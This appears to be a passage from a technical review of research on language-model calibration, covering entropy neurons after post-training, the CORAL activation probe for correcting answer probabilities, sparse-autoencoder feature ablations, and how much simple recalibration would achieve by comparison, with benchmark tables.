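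Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers rather than for predicting text, so this argument no longer applies. To test the theory on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same study sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated.

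*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* examined whether entropy neurons explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models, using five pairs from the Llama and Mistral families. In each model, the researchers took the quarter of final-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and selected the ten that affected the logits most evenly. At least eight of the ten neurons were the same in every pair, and a measure that combines the length of a neuron's output vector with how evenly it affects the logits hardly differed between versions. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

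This rules out a large change in which neurons are suited to regulating entropy, but the model may still use them differently, because the comparison covers only output weights and a neuron's effect also depends on its activation. If an entropy neuron had an average activation of 3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, it would shrink the logits much less in the chat model, even with the same output vector. Researchers could test whether activations explain the difference in entropy by copying these neurons' activations from the base model into the chat model and measuring how much of the difference disappears.

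Some of the miscalibration behaves like a change in the scale of the logits, since dividing them by 2.5 largely fixed it in Anthropic's models. Post-training could cause this by strengthening the features that promote an answer, without changing the entropy neurons.

### Predicting correctness from activations

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, use activations to improve accuracy and calibration together. They train a probe to predict how far each option's probability is from its ideal value. For option j with probability pⱼ, the target is

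rⱼ = 1 − pⱼ if the option is right, and −pⱼ if it is wrong

The model reads the question with each possible answer in turn. For each one, the probe receives the average activation over the answer's tokens at a single layer. The researchers shift the probe's predictions r̂ so that they add up to zero, then correct the probabilities:

p′ⱼ = pⱼ + γr̂ⱼ

The method sets any negative corrected values to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. A correction strength of γ = 1 worked best. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the probe predicts corrections of −0.20, +0.30, −0.05 and −0.05. With γ = 1, adding these gives 40%, 50%, 5% and 5%. The second option now ranks first, a change that temperature scaling can't make.

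Miao and colleagues call this steering, but the formula changes the output probabilities, not the activations. Its success therefore shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information or that changing a direction inside the model would have the same effect.

They trained one probe on 8,400 MMLU questions and another on questions from CommonsenseQA and RACE, using 10,000 questions for training and validation. They then applied the second probe to four new benchmarks without retraining. Across three chat models with 7 billion parameters, they report average relative improvements of 10% in accuracy and 50% in ECE on the original benchmarks, and 14% and 49% on the new ones. The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct show how much the gains vary:

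| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3% → 64.2% | 0.185 → 0.033 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% → 74.4% | 0.150 → 0.088 |
| RACE | 61.4% → 74.9% | 0.032 → 0.031 |
| ARC-Challenge (new) | 61.9% → 73.5% | 0.086 → 0.037 |
| HellaSwag (new) | 81.2% → 82.4% | 0.329 → 0.031 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 50.4% → 63.2% | 0.114 → 0.107 |
| Math-MC (new) | 44.9% → 45.7% | 0.202 → 0.032 |

Large improvements in accuracy and ECE mostly occur on different benchmarks. On RACE and OpenBookQA, the probe changes many answers but barely improves ECE. On HellaSwag and Math-MC, it changes the confidence much more than the accuracy. Some of the accuracy gains may come from correcting for how the answers are phrased.

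In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the probe worked best in layers 17 to 21, in the middle of the network. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (2025) instead found the most reliable confidence signals in the last few layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems. The two studies differ in method, model and task, so the best layer in one setting may not be the best in another.

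### Single features have little effect

Miao and colleagues also trained SAEs and tested 300 features that were often active and correlated with the probe's target. Ablating a single feature changed ECE by 0.0125 percentage points on average. Steering with groups of 50 to 300 of the most helpful features didn't improve accuracy or calibration either. With the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and ECE rose by 0.14. They conclude that the correctness signal is spread over many features, and that each carries too little of it for single-feature interventions to work.

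That conclusion is plausible, and it fits the weak correlations between single features and correctness in GPT-2 Small. But the experiment compares two different operations, since the ablations change the model's activations, while the probe reads them and corrects the output from outside the model. A fairer comparison would train a second probe on a few SAE features and apply the same correction. Choosing features partly by correlation may also have missed those with the largest effects, because correlation predicts effects poorly.

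The result is also consistent with features affecting confidence. Suppressing 55 features in Llama-3.1-8B cut entropy by three-quarters and left the model more overconfident. Features that change how sure a model is are apparently much easier to find than features that make its confidence more accurate.

### How much a simple recalibration would achieve

Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues include temperature scaling in their main comparisons. Miao and colleagues point out that temperature scaling can't improve accuracy, so the ability to do so is an advantage of their method. It is less clear how much of the gain in calibration requires a probe.

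The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much correcting the original confidences would lower the Brier score. Adding each bin's gap between accuracy and average confidence to the confidences in that bin would lower the score by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the ECE. For Mistral on MMLU, the reduction is at least 0.185² = 0.034, which brings the score from 0.226 to at most 0.192. This calculation assumes that the published Brier scores cover only the chosen answer. Their size fits that assumption better than it fits the paper's formula, which sums over all options.

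| Benchmark (Mistral) | Original Brier score | Highest possible score after recalibration | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.226 | 0.192 | 0.179 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.183 |
| RACE | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.156 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.218 | 0.211 | 0.163 |
| HellaSwag | 0.243 | 0.135 | 0.146 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.245 | 0.232 | 0.207 |
| Math-MC | 0.294 | 0.253 | 0.231 |

On CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, recalibration alone would beat CORAL. On MMLU, it would provide at least 72% of CORAL's improvement. The probe's clearest advantage is on RACE, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, where it also makes the answers much more accurate.

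This recalibration has two advantages over an ordinary fitted temperature. It can correct each level of confidence separately, and it uses the answers to the test questions. CORAL reached its scores on the four new benchmarks without using any of their answers.

A temperature fitted on one benchmark might not work on another. On HellaSwag, Mistral was right 81.2% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.188 of its ECE of 0.329. The rest must come from underconfidence, which needs a higher scale, while overconfidence needs a lower one. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), which proposes a calibration method for models trained on human preferences, therefore tests methods on questions like those used for fitting and on different ones.

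Some of the baselines in the CORAL study also need checking, including inference-time intervention, an earlier method that shifts the outputs of attention heads. For all three models, its published accuracy on HellaSwag is 0.916 times the original and its ECE is 0.370 times the original. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to give identical ratios, so CORAL's lead over this baseline is weak evidence until someone repeats the comparison. Fitting a single temperature to the probe's training questions and applying it to all seven benchmarks would be a more informative addition and would take little compute.
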